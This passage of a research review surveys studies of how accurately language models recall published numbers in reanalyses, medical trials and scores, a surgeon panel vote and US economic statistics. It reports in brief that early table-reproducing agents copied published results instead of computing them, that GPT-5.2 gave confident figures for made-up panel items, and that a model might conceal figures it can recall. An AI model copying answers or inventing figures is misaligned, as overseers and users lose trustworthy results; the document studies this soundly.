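| Claude Opus 4.7 from memory, probably out of 14 papers | Not reported | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with data, 169 studies | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with data, 82 studies | 95% | 40% | – |
| Human analysts, the same 82 studies | 83% | 28% | – |
| Individual human reanalyses, 100 studies | 74% | 34% | 57% |

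The last two rows draw on the same human reanalyses but differ, probably because Holtdirk and colleagues use one combined result per study, while Aczel and colleagues count every reanalysis separately. A majority can support the original conclusion even when some individuals do not, which would explain the rise from 74% to 83%. Combining the effect sizes can instead lower agreement. If four analysts get exactly the published 0.4 and a fifth gets 0.9, their average is 0.5, which counts as a miss.

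The model's lead over the human analysts does not show that it is better at statistics. The prompt required the model to follow the paper's methods section and commit to a single analysis, which would keep its work close to the original. The human analysts also had the paper but could depart from it, and some may have wanted to find something new. The model's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with the human analysts'.

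The 82 studies also seem unusually easy. The model came within 0.05 in about 41 of all 169 studies and about 33 of these 82 (40%), which leaves about 8 of the other 87 (9%). By the same subtraction, it reached the original conclusion in about two-thirds of the other studies, compared with 95% of the 82. One probable reason is that Aczel and colleagues had excluded papers whose results SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce. The 40% figure is therefore probably too high for a typical published study.

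### Rebuilding whole tables without seeing the results

Kohler and colleagues gave models much more detailed instructions but hid all the results. They took 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of published research, had classed as fully reproducible. One language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, without any results. Another copied the tables, and the system then blanked out every number. An agent, a language model with software that lets it read files and run code, received the description, the empty tables and the data. It had to write a program to fill in the tables, and it never saw the paper or the original code.

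The seven tested combinations of model and software got the sign of a coefficient right in 78% to 91% of cases. Always answering "positive" would have been right in 68%. These scores leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best combination, GPT-5.4 with the open-source software OpenCode, produced 81% of the coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 74% of all of them. That reduces its lead over always answering "positive" from 23 percentage points to about 6.

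Kohler and colleagues compared the agents' coefficients with the published ones in two ways. The first was to check whether the agent's coefficient fell within the 95% confidence interval of the published one, which extends 1.96 standard errors (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) on either side. The best combination did this for more than 80% of the coefficients it produced, and the worst for more than half. But the interval can be wide. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.69, so an answer of 0.15 counts as a match.

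The second, stricter measure grades each number by its percentage error, with an A for errors of up to 2% and a B for errors of up to 20%. The best combinations averaged an A on more than a fifth of the tables, and an A or B on more than 60%. As with recall, the agents got the sign right much more often than the exact number, even though they had the data and a description of the method.

These agents' higher scores can't be compared directly with those of Claude Opus 4.7 in the SCORE studies. The agents worked only on papers that people had already reproduced, and the row and column labels specified exactly which numbers to compute. Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model a one-sentence claim and let it choose the analysis. The two projects also measure closeness differently.

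Many of the agents' mismatches came from gaps in the papers. One paper did not explain how its data file coded political parties. One agent assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, and another correctly assumed that it was 200. The first agent's numbers were wrong, but it could not have found the right code in its instructions. Kohler and colleagues had a language model trace the causes of the mismatches, and it attributed the largest share to papers that described their own analysis incompletely or incorrectly. Mistakes by the agents were the second-largest cause, and they made up a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents.

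The agents' results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on the same 20 papers. More than 80% of tables moved by at most one grade, but about half of the individual coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount from one run to another. A single run may therefore match a published coefficient partly by luck.

Memory could have helped the agents, since most of the papers were old enough to be in their training text. In early versions of the system, the agents could see the published results and often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore checked the agents' programs for numbers typed in instead of computed from the data. They also compared five papers from before the models' August 2025 knowledge cutoff with five from after it. The agents did slightly better on the newer papers, which they could not have memorized, but the difference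 was not statistically significant. With only five papers in each group, a modest benefit from memory could easily have gone unnoticed.

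## Diagnostic statistics, trial results and panel votes in medicine

Tests of how well language models recall medical results often ask for a range, or whether a trial succeeded, rather than an exact figure. Models do better than guessing on these questions, but clues and common answers explain part of their success. Results varied widely when researchers asked for exact figures. Claude Opus 4.8 gave every point value in a well-known clinical score correctly, while GPT-5.2 gave the same percentage for a real vote among surgeons and for one that never took place.

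### Which range does the figure fall in?

Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, compared how well language models answer questions about typical findings and about numbers. They generated 105,222 multiple-choice questions from a database owned by the medical software company Kahun. Medical experts mapped the database's relations between diseases, symptoms, tests and risk factors from more than 50,000 publications.

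A "semantic" question asks what is most typical, such as which age group Crohn's disease most commonly affects. A "numeric" question asks which range a figure falls in. One asks how common dysuria (painful urination) is in female patients and offers three ranges: more than 54%, 5% to 54%, and less than 5%. Every question also has an "I do not know" option.

Semantic questions also depend on numbers. The database has a figure for each option, and the correct answer is the option with the highest figure, though any option within 10% of that figure also counts as correct. So a model has to rank several figures in a semantic question and estimate the size of one figure in a numeric one.

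Avnat and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, two leading models of early 2024, on 24,542 of the questions. In the table, accuracy covers only the questions a model answered. The last row counts "I do not know" as a wrong answer.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, semantic questions | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy, numeric questions | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Share of semantic questions answered | 94.6% | 98.3% |
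| Share of numeric questions answered | 63.7% | 96.4% |
| Correct answers as a share of all numeric questions | 39.0% | 54.7% |

(The results table in the published paper has two numeric values in the wrong cells, which makes Claude 3's answer rate of 63.66% look like GPT-4's accuracy.)

Claude 3 was 7 points less accurate on numeric questions than on semantic ones, and GPT-4 was 12 points less accurate. Some of this gap may come from the question format. Semantic questions can have more options and several correct answers, so guessing would produce a different score on them. Avnat and colleagues do not report that score.

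Claude 3 seems to have skipped many of the harder numeric questions. On the 13,867 that both models answered, Claude 3 got 61.2% right and GPT-4 got 59.5%. By subtraction, GPT-4 got 51.5% right on the 7,348 that only it answered. Claude 3's lead in numeric accuracy is therefore less than half as large when the models are compared on the same questions. Across types of disorder, however, a model's response rate did not reliably predict its accuracy.

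### How much of this a guesser could do

Avnat and colleagues report that, on a random sample of 100 numeric questions, choosing at random would get 33% right and always choosing the most common answer would get 47%. Claude 3 averaged 64% and GPT-4 56%, while two doctors and four medical students averaged 82%. Without the option to answer "I do not know", the averages fell to 59%, 53% and 78% respectively. GPT-4 was then only six points above always choosing the most common answer, a gap that could be due to chance in a sample of 100.

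The middle range is often correct because of how Avnat and colleagues set the boundaries. For percentages, they took the median of all the figures for that type of question, then went up and down by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between a figure and that median. In the dysuria example, the boundaries of 5% and 54% imply a median of 29.5% and a deviation of 24.5 points:

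29.5 − 24.5 = 5

29.5 + 24.5 = 54

By definition, about half of the figures lie within one such deviation of the median. In the full set, the middle range is correct for 52% of the three-range questions. Someone with no medical knowledge could therefore get about half of them right by always choosing the middle range.

Claude 3 seems to have benefited from this. According to the supplement to Avnat and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the study, the model was right 81% of the time when the correct answer was the middle range, 47% when it was the low range and 37% when it was the high range, as we would expect from a model that favours the middle. GPT-4 had the opposite pattern, with 48% for the middle range and 64% for each of the others.

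Averaging each model's three rates removes the advantage of favouring the middle range. Someone who always chose the same range would then score 33%. Claude 3 scores 55% and GPT-4 59%, which reverses their order. Both scores are well above 33%, which suggests that the models had at least a rough idea of the size of many of the figures.

These questions require only a rough idea of the percentage. A model that estimates that 10% of patients have a symptom gets full credit if the database figure is 50%, since both are between 5% and 54%. The database figure also may not match any published result, because it is the midpoint between a low and a high estimate, and Avnat and colleagues averaged the midpoints when several entries produced the same question. An accuracy of 61% on ranges is therefore very weak evidence of how often the models could state a published percentage.

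GPT-4 was less accurate on rare disorders (53%) than on common ones (59%). Claude 3 was slightly more accurate on rare disorders (64% compared with 60%), but it also skipped a larger share of them, so the questions it did answer may have been easier.

Kahun funded the study and employed 11 of its 15 authors. It developed its own diagnostic tool from the same database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable. It also supplied the answers that counted as correct. The doctors and students scored 82%, which is some reassurance that most of those answers are reasonable.

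### A newer model and an exact clinical score

Models newer than Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 can recall at least some medical figures exactly. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a rule that doctors use to estimate how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The rule gives points for nine findings, including 1 point for being over 65, 2 for active cancer, 3 for a previous clot and 5 for a heart rate of at least 95.

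Heston and Hwang listed the nine findings without naming the score and asked the model how much weight to give each one. It gave all nine published values in all 20 runs, ten of which used different wording and a different order. If each value could be any whole number from 1 to 5, there would be nearly two million possible sets:

5⁹ = 1,953,125

Medical knowledge would rule out many of them, but it could hardly single out the published one. The model must have remembered it.

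The model was much worse at using the values. A score of 0 to 3 points means low risk, 4 to 10 intermediate and 11 or more high. A 72-year-old with active cancer, a previous clot and a heart rate of 104 has 1 + 2 + 3 + 5 = 11 points, the minimum for high risk. Heston and Hwang described all 384 possible combinations of findings and asked the model for the risk category, again without mentioning the score. The model's category matched the score's for 42% of patients when the description listed every finding as present or absent. This rose to 63% when the description listed only the findings that were present and said the patient had no others.

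Some of this disagreement may not be error, because nobody had told the model to use the score. But the model often showed its working and named a Geneva score unprompted. When it also gave a total, the total was correct 53% of the time with the first kind of description and 92% with the second. Checking only whether the model knew the point values would not have revealed these errors.

The revised Geneva score is unusually easy to recall. It is in international guidelines, so its point values probably appear in many more documents than a typical study's results. The test shows that Claude Opus 4.8 can recall a set of medical figures exactly, but it doesn't show how the model would do on Kahun's questions.

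### Trial results from a title

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers normally choose a primary endpoint, the main outcome by which they will judge the treatment. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 250 randomized cancer trials had met its primary endpoint. The trials were published in seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. The models had to answer "positive" or "negative" and could not abstain.

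In some runs the models saw the title and abstract, and in others only the title or the DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article online. Always answering "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time, the share of trials that were positive.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
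| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |

Given only the DOI, the models scored 5 to 9 points above the guesser. Only GPT-5.2 clearly beat it, with a 95% interval of 61% to 73%. The other two had intervals of 57% to 69%, so they may have done no better than the guesser.

Even GPT-5.2's lead may come from clues in the DOIs rather than memory of the results. A DOI can reveal the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may publish a higher share of positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest checking this with invented DOIs that match the real ones in publisher and year. A model that did as well with those would not be remembering individual trials.

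Titles helped much more, putting the models 21 to 30 points above the guesser. Few of the titles gave the result away outright. For another part of the study, Windisch and colleagues rewrote the abstracts to reverse every result, and they had to change the title for only 13 of the 250 trials. Suppose a model read the answer from those 13 titles and called all the other trials positive. It would get about 151 right:

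13 + 0.584 × 237 ≈ 151

That is 61%, far below the 79% to 88% that the models achieved, so they must have used something else.

The models may have recalled the trials or inferred the results. A title usually names the treatment and the disease, so a model that has learned that the drug later became standard treatment can infer that its big trial probably succeeded. Windisch and colleagues think the scores probably reflect some mixture of hints in the titles and recognition of well-known trials, and their test can't separate the two.

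Any memorized results rarely overrode the text in the prompt. When the abstract had a reversed result, the models gave the reversed answer for 96% to 99% of trials. Adding the original DOI lowered this rate by about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude and had almost no effect on GPT-5.2.

The test also asked only for a direction, so it can't show whether the models knew the size of any trial's effect.

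### Do models recognise the trials?

Newer models can recognise a large share of cancer trials. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four models the designs of 675 Phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval of a treatment. Fezzi left out the titles and asked for each trial's eight-digit number in the US trial registry. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the exact number for 69% of trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%.

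Nobody can work out a registry number from a trial's design, so the models' correct answers are strong evidence of memory. They also show that models can store long, arbitrary numbers for hundreds of similar items under the right conditions. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was much less informative, because every model said yes to at least 89% of the trials.

The models were less reliable about what had happened in the trials. Fezzi asked whether each trial had run to completion or stopped early. This is a different question from whether the treatment worked, since poor efficacy was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the larger set from which the 675 trials came. When the models gave a definite answer, their accuracy ranged from 72% for DeepSeek to 87% for Claude. But 75% of the trials had run to completion, so always answering "completed" would have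 been about as accurate as the weaker models. Of the trials that Claude classified as stopped, 30% had finished, compared with 53% for DeepSeek.

As with GPT-4o and Hackergame, a model can know exactly which trial a question is about and still be wrong about its outcome.

Fezzi also had the models estimate each trial's chance of completion and scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

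A trial's description can accidentally reveal its outcome, because when a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who had joined by then. The median stopped trial had 47% of its planned patients, compared with 102% for completed trials. Ranking the trials by this ratio alone, without any memory or medical knowledge, gives an AUC of 0.755. Fezzi therefore ran the test again without the number of patients.

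Without that clue, Claude Opus 5.5 still scored 0.90 from a description of the design and 0.89 from just the title and registry number. On 136 other trials whose status became final after 1 December 2025, its score fell to 0.72, and the other models' scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.65.

The fall could mean that the models could no longer rely on memory, or that the later trials were harder to predict. To test for memory, Fezzi compared Claude Opus 5.5, which has a training cutoff of June 2026, with GPT-5.5, which has a cutoff of December 2025. If Claude led because it remembered outcomes, its lead should have been largest for the 93 trials that became final between the two cutoffs. Its lead was only 0.01 for those trials, compared with 0.24 for the 43 trials that became final after both cutoffs, which suggests that memory does not explain why Claude did better. The 0.24 is very imprecise,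 though, because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early.

Fezzi's results support both explanations for the models' high scores on Windisch and colleagues' title question. Models recognise many cancer trials, and the best ones can also predict something about trials whose outcomes probably weren't in their training data. The 250 trials from major journals are probably better known than most of Fezzi's, which makes memory more likely. But Fezzi tested newer models on a different question, so the results don't show how much memory contributed to the title scores. Asking the title question about trials published after the models' training cutoffs would be a better way to find out.

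### A surgeons' vote and a made-up item

In early 2025, a panel of 77 spine surgeons voted on what studies of endoscopic surgery for disc disease should report. (In endoscopic surgery, the surgeon works through a small opening with a camera.) The 183 proposed items included whether the patient smokes and the settings of the irrigation pump. After three rounds of voting, the panel had agreed on 99.

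A model can't work out from medical knowledge exactly what share of a panel of surgeons voted for a proposal. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search off. They first asked the models to rate the proposals themselves, then asked what the models remembered about the panel.

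On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated how strongly they agreed that studies should report each of the 166 items with published votes. İyigün and colleagues compared the ratings with the votes using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the items. The correlation was 0.71 for Gemini, 0.62 for Claude and 0.57 for GPT-5.2, so the models tended to give higher ratings to the items that more surgeons had supported.

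They were much worse at identifying the items the panel had rejected. Between 81% and 96% of each model's ratings were 4 or 5, although the panel strongly supported only 82 of the 166 items. All three models endorsed reporting the use of forceps and graspers, which only 30% of the surgeons had supported. In total, 31 items were endorsed by every model but by fewer than half of the panel.

İyigün and colleagues also sorted the ratings into three levels to match the panel's categories of strong agreement, moderate agreement and no consensus. The models matched the panel on 51% to 52% of items, only slightly more than the 49% (82 of 166) they would have matched by agreeing with every item (a rating of 5).

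The wording of the question explains some of this. On a subset of 40 items, İyigün and colleagues told the models to reply with a single digit and not to decline. GPT-5.2's share of 4s and 5s fell from 95% to 65%, and Gemini's from 85% to 70%, while Claude's hardly changed. The models' ranking of the items still matched the panel's about as well as before.

A low rating for an item that the panel liked is not necessarily a mistake, since the votes record the opinions of one group of surgeons, most of them European. But how the panel voted is a matter of fact, and the models did badly on questions about it. İyigün and colleagues used ten probes. Nine were questions about the article, its authors, its voting rules and particular items, and the tenth was a check that the model had not searched for the answers. Two of the nine were about items that did not exist.

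İyigün and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 gave confident figures in reply to seven probes and that one was correct, though two of the probes asked for a category rather than a number. They marked a reply about the voting rules as partly right. The correct figure was 92%, the share of surgeons who wanted studies to report irrigation pump settings, but GPT-5.2 also gave 92% for one of the made-up items.

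The correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memory, since GPT-5.2 may tend to output 92% when it can't recall a vote. One repeated value doesn't prove that the correct answer was a guess, but İyigün and colleagues reasonably treat 92% as a default answer.

The other models invented less. Gemini gave a wrong percentage for the pump settings and a wrong category for another real item, but said it did not recall the made-up items. Claude declined the questions about individual items, although the results table records a partial answer on pump settings. There were too few probes to estimate how often any of these models would invent a figure.

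GPT-5.2's correlation with the panel barely changed when İyigün and colleagues removed the pump settings from the analysis (0.565 to 0.564). The correlation does not seem to come from recall of individual votes. General knowledge of surgery is enough to guess that surgeons care more about a patient's symptoms than about the type of forceps. Claude, which gave almost no figures, had a slightly higher correlation than GPT-5.2, which gave several wrong ones. The correlation would therefore not help a user decide whether to trust a percentage from either model.

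The panel's article appeared only in 2025, so the models may never have trained on it. If so, the probes show how differently models can respond when they don't have the figure, but not how well they remember votes they have read about. Claude gave no number for most of these votes, while GPT-5.2 usually gave a wrong one.

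## Official statistics on the US economy

Language models can recall some official US statistics almost exactly, such as the unemployment rate and recent inflation. The evidence on economic growth is mixed. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings, whereas Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o was off by only 0.15 percentage points on average. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. (In 2026, Kotawala asked Claude Opus 4.7 for unemployment and inflation in 30 months each, and every answer was within 0.25 points.)

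Growth in a single quarter can have several official values, whereas a trial normally has one published odds ratio. The government publishes a first estimate soon after the quarter ends and then revises it, sometimes years later. A model can therefore recall real information about a quarter and still give a figure that nobody published.

### Four statistics since the 1940s

Crane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly values of four statistics:

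- the unemployment rate, averaged over the quarter
- inflation, measured as the change in consumer prices over four quarters
- growth in real GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, adjusted for inflation
- growth in industrial production

Crane and colleagues instructed the model to reason step by step before giving its number. They asked it each question ten times and averaged the answers.

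The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for some of the decades. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more than they do in the mean absolute error.

| | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Inflation | 1.46 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth | 3.68 | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
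| Industrial production growth | 13.45 | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

In the 2010s, the unemployment rate fell by about 0.16 percentage points in an average quarter. An error of 0.07 points is less than half of that, so the model recalled more than the general trend.

The model's answers for GDP growth had a correlation of about 0.79 with the published figures. As with GPT-5.4's answers for temperature, a model can achieve a high correlation by knowing only the broad pattern. On a chart, the model's answers form a much smoother line than the published figures. For industrial production, they show almost none of the movement from quarter to quarter.

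Part of the reason is that the two growth statistics vary more from quarter to quarter. They are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow in a year at the quarter's pace. Growth of 0.5% in a quarter becomes an annual rate of 2.0%, and growth of 1.0% becomes 4.1%, so a half-point difference between quarters becomes a two-point difference in the published figures. Inflation over four quarters is much steadier, because each value shares three of its four quarters with the next.

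It is hard to say whether the model remembers older figures less well. Its training data may contain less text about the 1950s, but the economy was also more volatile then. If the model answers with something like an average of several quarters, its errors will be larger for volatile decades even if its memory of them is no worse.

Some answers were plainly not recalled. In a presentation of the work, Crane and colleagues show the model's reply to a question about the first estimate of GDP growth for the last quarter of 1945. The reply worked from the end of the war, a likely fall in government spending and a likely recovery in consumer spending to a range of −2% to −5%, and then gave −3.5% as the answer. Someone who saw only that number could not tell it from a remembered one. Official quarterly figures for real GDP start only in 1947, so there was probably no such estimate to remember.

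### Mixing first estimates with revisions

Crane and colleagues suspected that the model was blending different published values for the same quarter. To test this, they checked which published figures predicted its answers for revised GDP growth from 1980 to 2019. The revised figures alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the answers. Adding the first estimates raised the share to 74%, which should not have happened if the model had been recalling only revised figures. Both sets of figures were statistically significant.

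They then looked for the weighted average of the two published values that best matched the answers:

model's answer ≈ 0.41 × first estimate + 0.59 × revised figure

Suppose the government first estimated growth at 2.0% and later revised it, once, to 3.0%. The formula gives

0.41 × 2.0 + 0.59 × 3.0 ≈ 2.6

The government never published 2.6% for that quarter. That answer is 0.4 points from the revised figure and 0.6 points from the first estimate, so it would be wrong against either one with a tolerance of 0.25 points.

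Asking explicitly for the first estimate helped only a little. The weights changed to 0.66 on the first estimate and 0.34 on the revised figure, which gives about 2.3% in the example. The model's two answers would differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point, although the published values are one percentage point apart.

A likely explanation is that text about GDP often doesn't make clear which version of the figure it uses. News stories from the week of the release give the first estimate, while history books give a revised one.

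The formula doesn't prove that any single answer was a blend, though, because Crane and colleagues averaged ten answers for each quarter. If the model answered 2.0% four times and 3.0% six times, the average would also be 2.6%, even though the government had published both figures. The model might also have recalled the first estimate for some quarters and the revised figure for others.

Alternatively, the model may have learned only roughly how strong the economy was. Both published values are imperfect measures of that strength, so both would help predict the model's answers even if it could recall neither. The weights changed when the question changed, which is some evidence against this explanation because it suggests that the model could partly distinguish the two versions.

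### Mixing neighbouring quarters

The smoothness of the model's answers suggests that it also blends figures from neighboring quarters. If growth was 1% in one quarter and 5% in the next, a model that blends them might answer 2% for the first.

Looking for this directly is difficult, because neighbouring quarters often resemble each other anyway. Crane and colleagues therefore looked at surprises, meaning the part of the next quarter's growth that forecasters at the time had not expected. The test works like this:

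1. Ask the model for the first estimate of growth in a quarter, and tell it not to use any information about later quarters.
2. Calculate the recall error, which is the published first estimate minus the model's answer.
3. Calculate the surprise, which is growth in the next quarter minus the median prediction for it in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.
4. Check whether the surprises are related to the recall errors.

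If a model follows the instruction, its errors shouldn't depend on what happened next. An unexpectedly strong next quarter will raise its answer if it mixes in data from that quarter, making the recall error negative.

The simplest version of the test found no relationship. But recall errors also depend on other things, such as how far growth in the quarter itself was from normal, and these could hide the effect. Crane and colleagues therefore repeated the test, controlling for growth in that quarter and the two before it, and for the forecast for the next one. Each point of surprise was then associated with a recall error 0.16 points lower for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points lower for 1960 to 1989. Both results were statistically significant.

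Based on the 1990–2024 estimate, if forecasters expected 2% growth next quarter and actual growth was 4%, the difference would raise the model's answer for the current quarter by about 0.33 percentage points. This effect is small, but enough to put an otherwise correct answer outside a tolerance of 0.25 points.

Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and not decisive. If the model mainly averaged neighbouring quarters, the simple version of the test should probably have shown it too. The controlled version also shows no sign of averaging when it covers all of 1960 to 2024, including 2020, perhaps because the huge swings of the pandemic outweigh everything else in the data.

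The test also assumes that the surprises were unforeseeable. Professional forecasters make some predictable mistakes, so a model could have anticipated part of a surprise without any information from the future. Crane and colleagues find this implausible, because the model would have to predict the next quarter better than the professionals, and that prediction would then have to distort its recall of the current quarter.

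The controlled version also gives a rough measure of how much the model understates the swings in growth. With the other quantities held constant, an extra point of growth in a quarter raised the model's answer for that quarter by only about 0.48 points from 1990 on, and by about 0.23 points for 1960 to 1989.

A model can also confuse neighbouring periods without averaging them, by giving the correct value for one period as the value for another. Kotawala trained a small model on an invented monthly series. In one run, the model gave the highest probability to a wrong value 15 times, and 11 of those values were correct for an adjacent month.

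### Ten similar answers can all be wrong

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave ten answers for GDP growth in each quarter, and their standard deviation averaged 0.79 percentage points. Crane and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. In a simple model, that would make every answer the same, but the standard deviation only fell to 0.76.

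Averaging reduces the effect of the randomness. With ten answers, the uncertainty in the average is

0.79 / √10 ≈ 0.25

and a 95% interval extends about 0.5 points either side. This interval says roughly where the average would settle if someone kept asking the model the same question. It says nothing about how close that average is to the published figure.

The expected squared error of the averaged answer has two parts:

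squared error = (model's long-run average − published figure)² + (standard deviation)² / number of answers

Asking the model more times reduces only the part of the squared error that comes from randomness in its answers, which is about 0.06 with ten answers. The model's root mean squared error for GDP growth in the 2010s was 1.07, which is a mean squared error of about 1.14. Randomness therefore accounts for only around 5% of the squared error, and asking a thousand times would hardly have reduced it.

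The model's repeated answers for inflation were also close together, but its estimates for the 1970s were too high by about one point on average. Kotawala found something similar in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its repeated answers for the same month's stock-market return were only about 0.06 points apart, but its average error was about 0.77 points.

Disagreement between answers is still a useful warning, since 1% and 4% can't both be the published figure. Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers for industrial production varied a lot and were also the least accurate. Agreement is much less informative, because a model can repeat the same error every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these repeated errors stay as common, or become more common, in larger models, while inconsistent errors become rarer. Different models often make different repeated errors, so asking a second model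 may reveal more than asking the first one again.

### More exact recall from GPT-4o

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for monthly statistics and quarterly GDP figures from January 1990 to September 2023, just before its training cutoff. They also asked for values after the cutoff, up to February 2025. For GDP growth and inflation, they asked for the earliest published estimate. They requested a precise number and a confidence rating, and did not tell the model to reason first.

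The table compares the model's mean absolute errors, in percentage points, with those of someone who always answers with the average of the series.

| | GPT-4o, before cutoff | Always the average | GPT-4o, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 1.93 | 0.95 |

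Always guessing the average is a weak baseline. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model can make a decent guess for the following year from only the last value before its cutoff. GPT-4o's errors after the cutoff are a better guide to what it can do without memory, although they cover only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP. Its unemployment error was still about nine times smaller before the cutoff, when the answers could have been in its training data, than after it.

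The government reports the unemployment rate to one decimal place. If GPT-4o also answered to one decimal place, every wrong answer was off by at least 0.1 points, so its average error of 0.03 points means that at least about two-thirds of its answers were exactly right.

The model did worse on the direction of the monthly change, which it got right 83% of the time, because unemployment often moves by only 0.1 points or not at all. If the rate falls from 4.0% to 3.9% and the model answers 3.9% for both months, one figure is exact and the other is off by 0.1 points, but the answers show no change.

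Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested three statistics that aren't rates: the number of jobs added each month, the number of new homes started, and the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect the stock market to be. They measured these errors as a percentage of the true value. The average error for jobs was large, at 66%, but percentages exaggerate errors when the true value is small. If the economy added 10,000 jobs and the model answered 50,000, the error would be 400%.

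From October 2014 to September 2023, the average error for jobs was 0.00%, so essentially all 108 answers were exact. Nobody could infer numbers like these from a general sense of the economy. The errors for housing starts and the VIX in that period were also small, at 1.06% and 0.34%.

### Why the two models' results differ

Crane and colleagues suggested that differences in the model or the prompt might explain why Lopez-Lira and colleagues found more accurate recall than they did. There is some evidence for both explanations.

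Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, nearly the same questions. Its average error was 0.48 points for GDP growth, about three times GPT-4o's, and 0.06 points for unemployment, about twice GPT-4o's. Models of the same period can therefore differ a lot in accuracy, especially on GDP.

Small changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only knowledge from up to the end of 2010. For quarters from 1990 to 2010, which this restriction should not have affected, the average error was 0.11 points when the restriction appeared only in the background instructions and 0.22 points when it appeared only in the question.

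Another difference is that Crane and colleagues mainly asked for revised figures, while Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for first estimates of GDP growth. Claude Sonnet 3.5's root mean squared error for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55 when it had to give first estimates. First estimates get most of the news coverage, so they may be easier to recall. The step-by-step instruction may also have increased errors if it led the model to reason its way to a plausible number, as it did for 1945, but neither team tested this.

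Some of the gap comes from the different error measures. If a model gets nine figures exactly right and misses the tenth by 1 point, its mean absolute error is 0.1 but its root mean squared error is 0.32. Even so, 0.55 is well above GPT-4o's 0.15, and GPT-4o's figure covers a longer period that includes the pandemic. The units probably don't explain the difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe GDP growth as year-over-year in one experiment, but their values vary widely, which fits annual rates like those in the other study.

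Neither team gave both models the same prompt, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from each cause.

### Forecasts of the past

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that economists can't test how well a language model forecasts by using periods that its training data covers, even if they instruct it to forecast as if it were an earlier date. Economists are drawn to this method because they can compare the forecasts with what happened instead of waiting for new data.

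Suppose a researcher tells a model to act as an economist in mid-2008 and forecast growth for the end of the year. A forecast of a deep recession may come from good reasoning about the early signs or from recall of the financial crisis. If the model forecasts mild growth, it may have made an ordinary forecasting error, or it may be imitating what economists were saying at the time even though it was trained on text about the crisis.

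The researcher wants to know what a model trained only on text from before mid-2008 would forecast, but that model doesn't exist. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the existing model's forecast doesn't rule out any forecast the missing model could have made.

The experiment with the 2010 limit shows that an instruction can fail badly. When the limit appeared only in the background instructions, GPT-4o correctly said whether growth was above 2.5% for 98% of the quarters from 2011 on, about the same as for earlier quarters. Its accuracy fell to 40% after its real cutoff, though this covered very few quarters. When the question repeated the limit, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and did worse on the rest. That looks more like obedience, but a model could produce the same results by concealing figures it could recall.

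Crane and colleagues reached a less absolute view by studying errors instead of accuracy. An accurate forecast may come from skill, but it is hard to see why skill would make a model's memory of one quarter depend on surprises in the next. They also found Claude Sonnet 3.5's supposed forecasts for 1995 to 2019 were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, and often slightly better. They suspect the model knew things it shouldn't have known but remembered them too vaguely to gain much.

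A model simulating a forecaster must also recall which statistics were available on a given day. Crane and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on 13 monthly indicators over 60 weeks from January 2014. On 20% of days, most of the model's answers for at least one indicator treated an unpublished figure as already released. Errors for any single indicator were much rarer and usually fell within a few days of the actual release.

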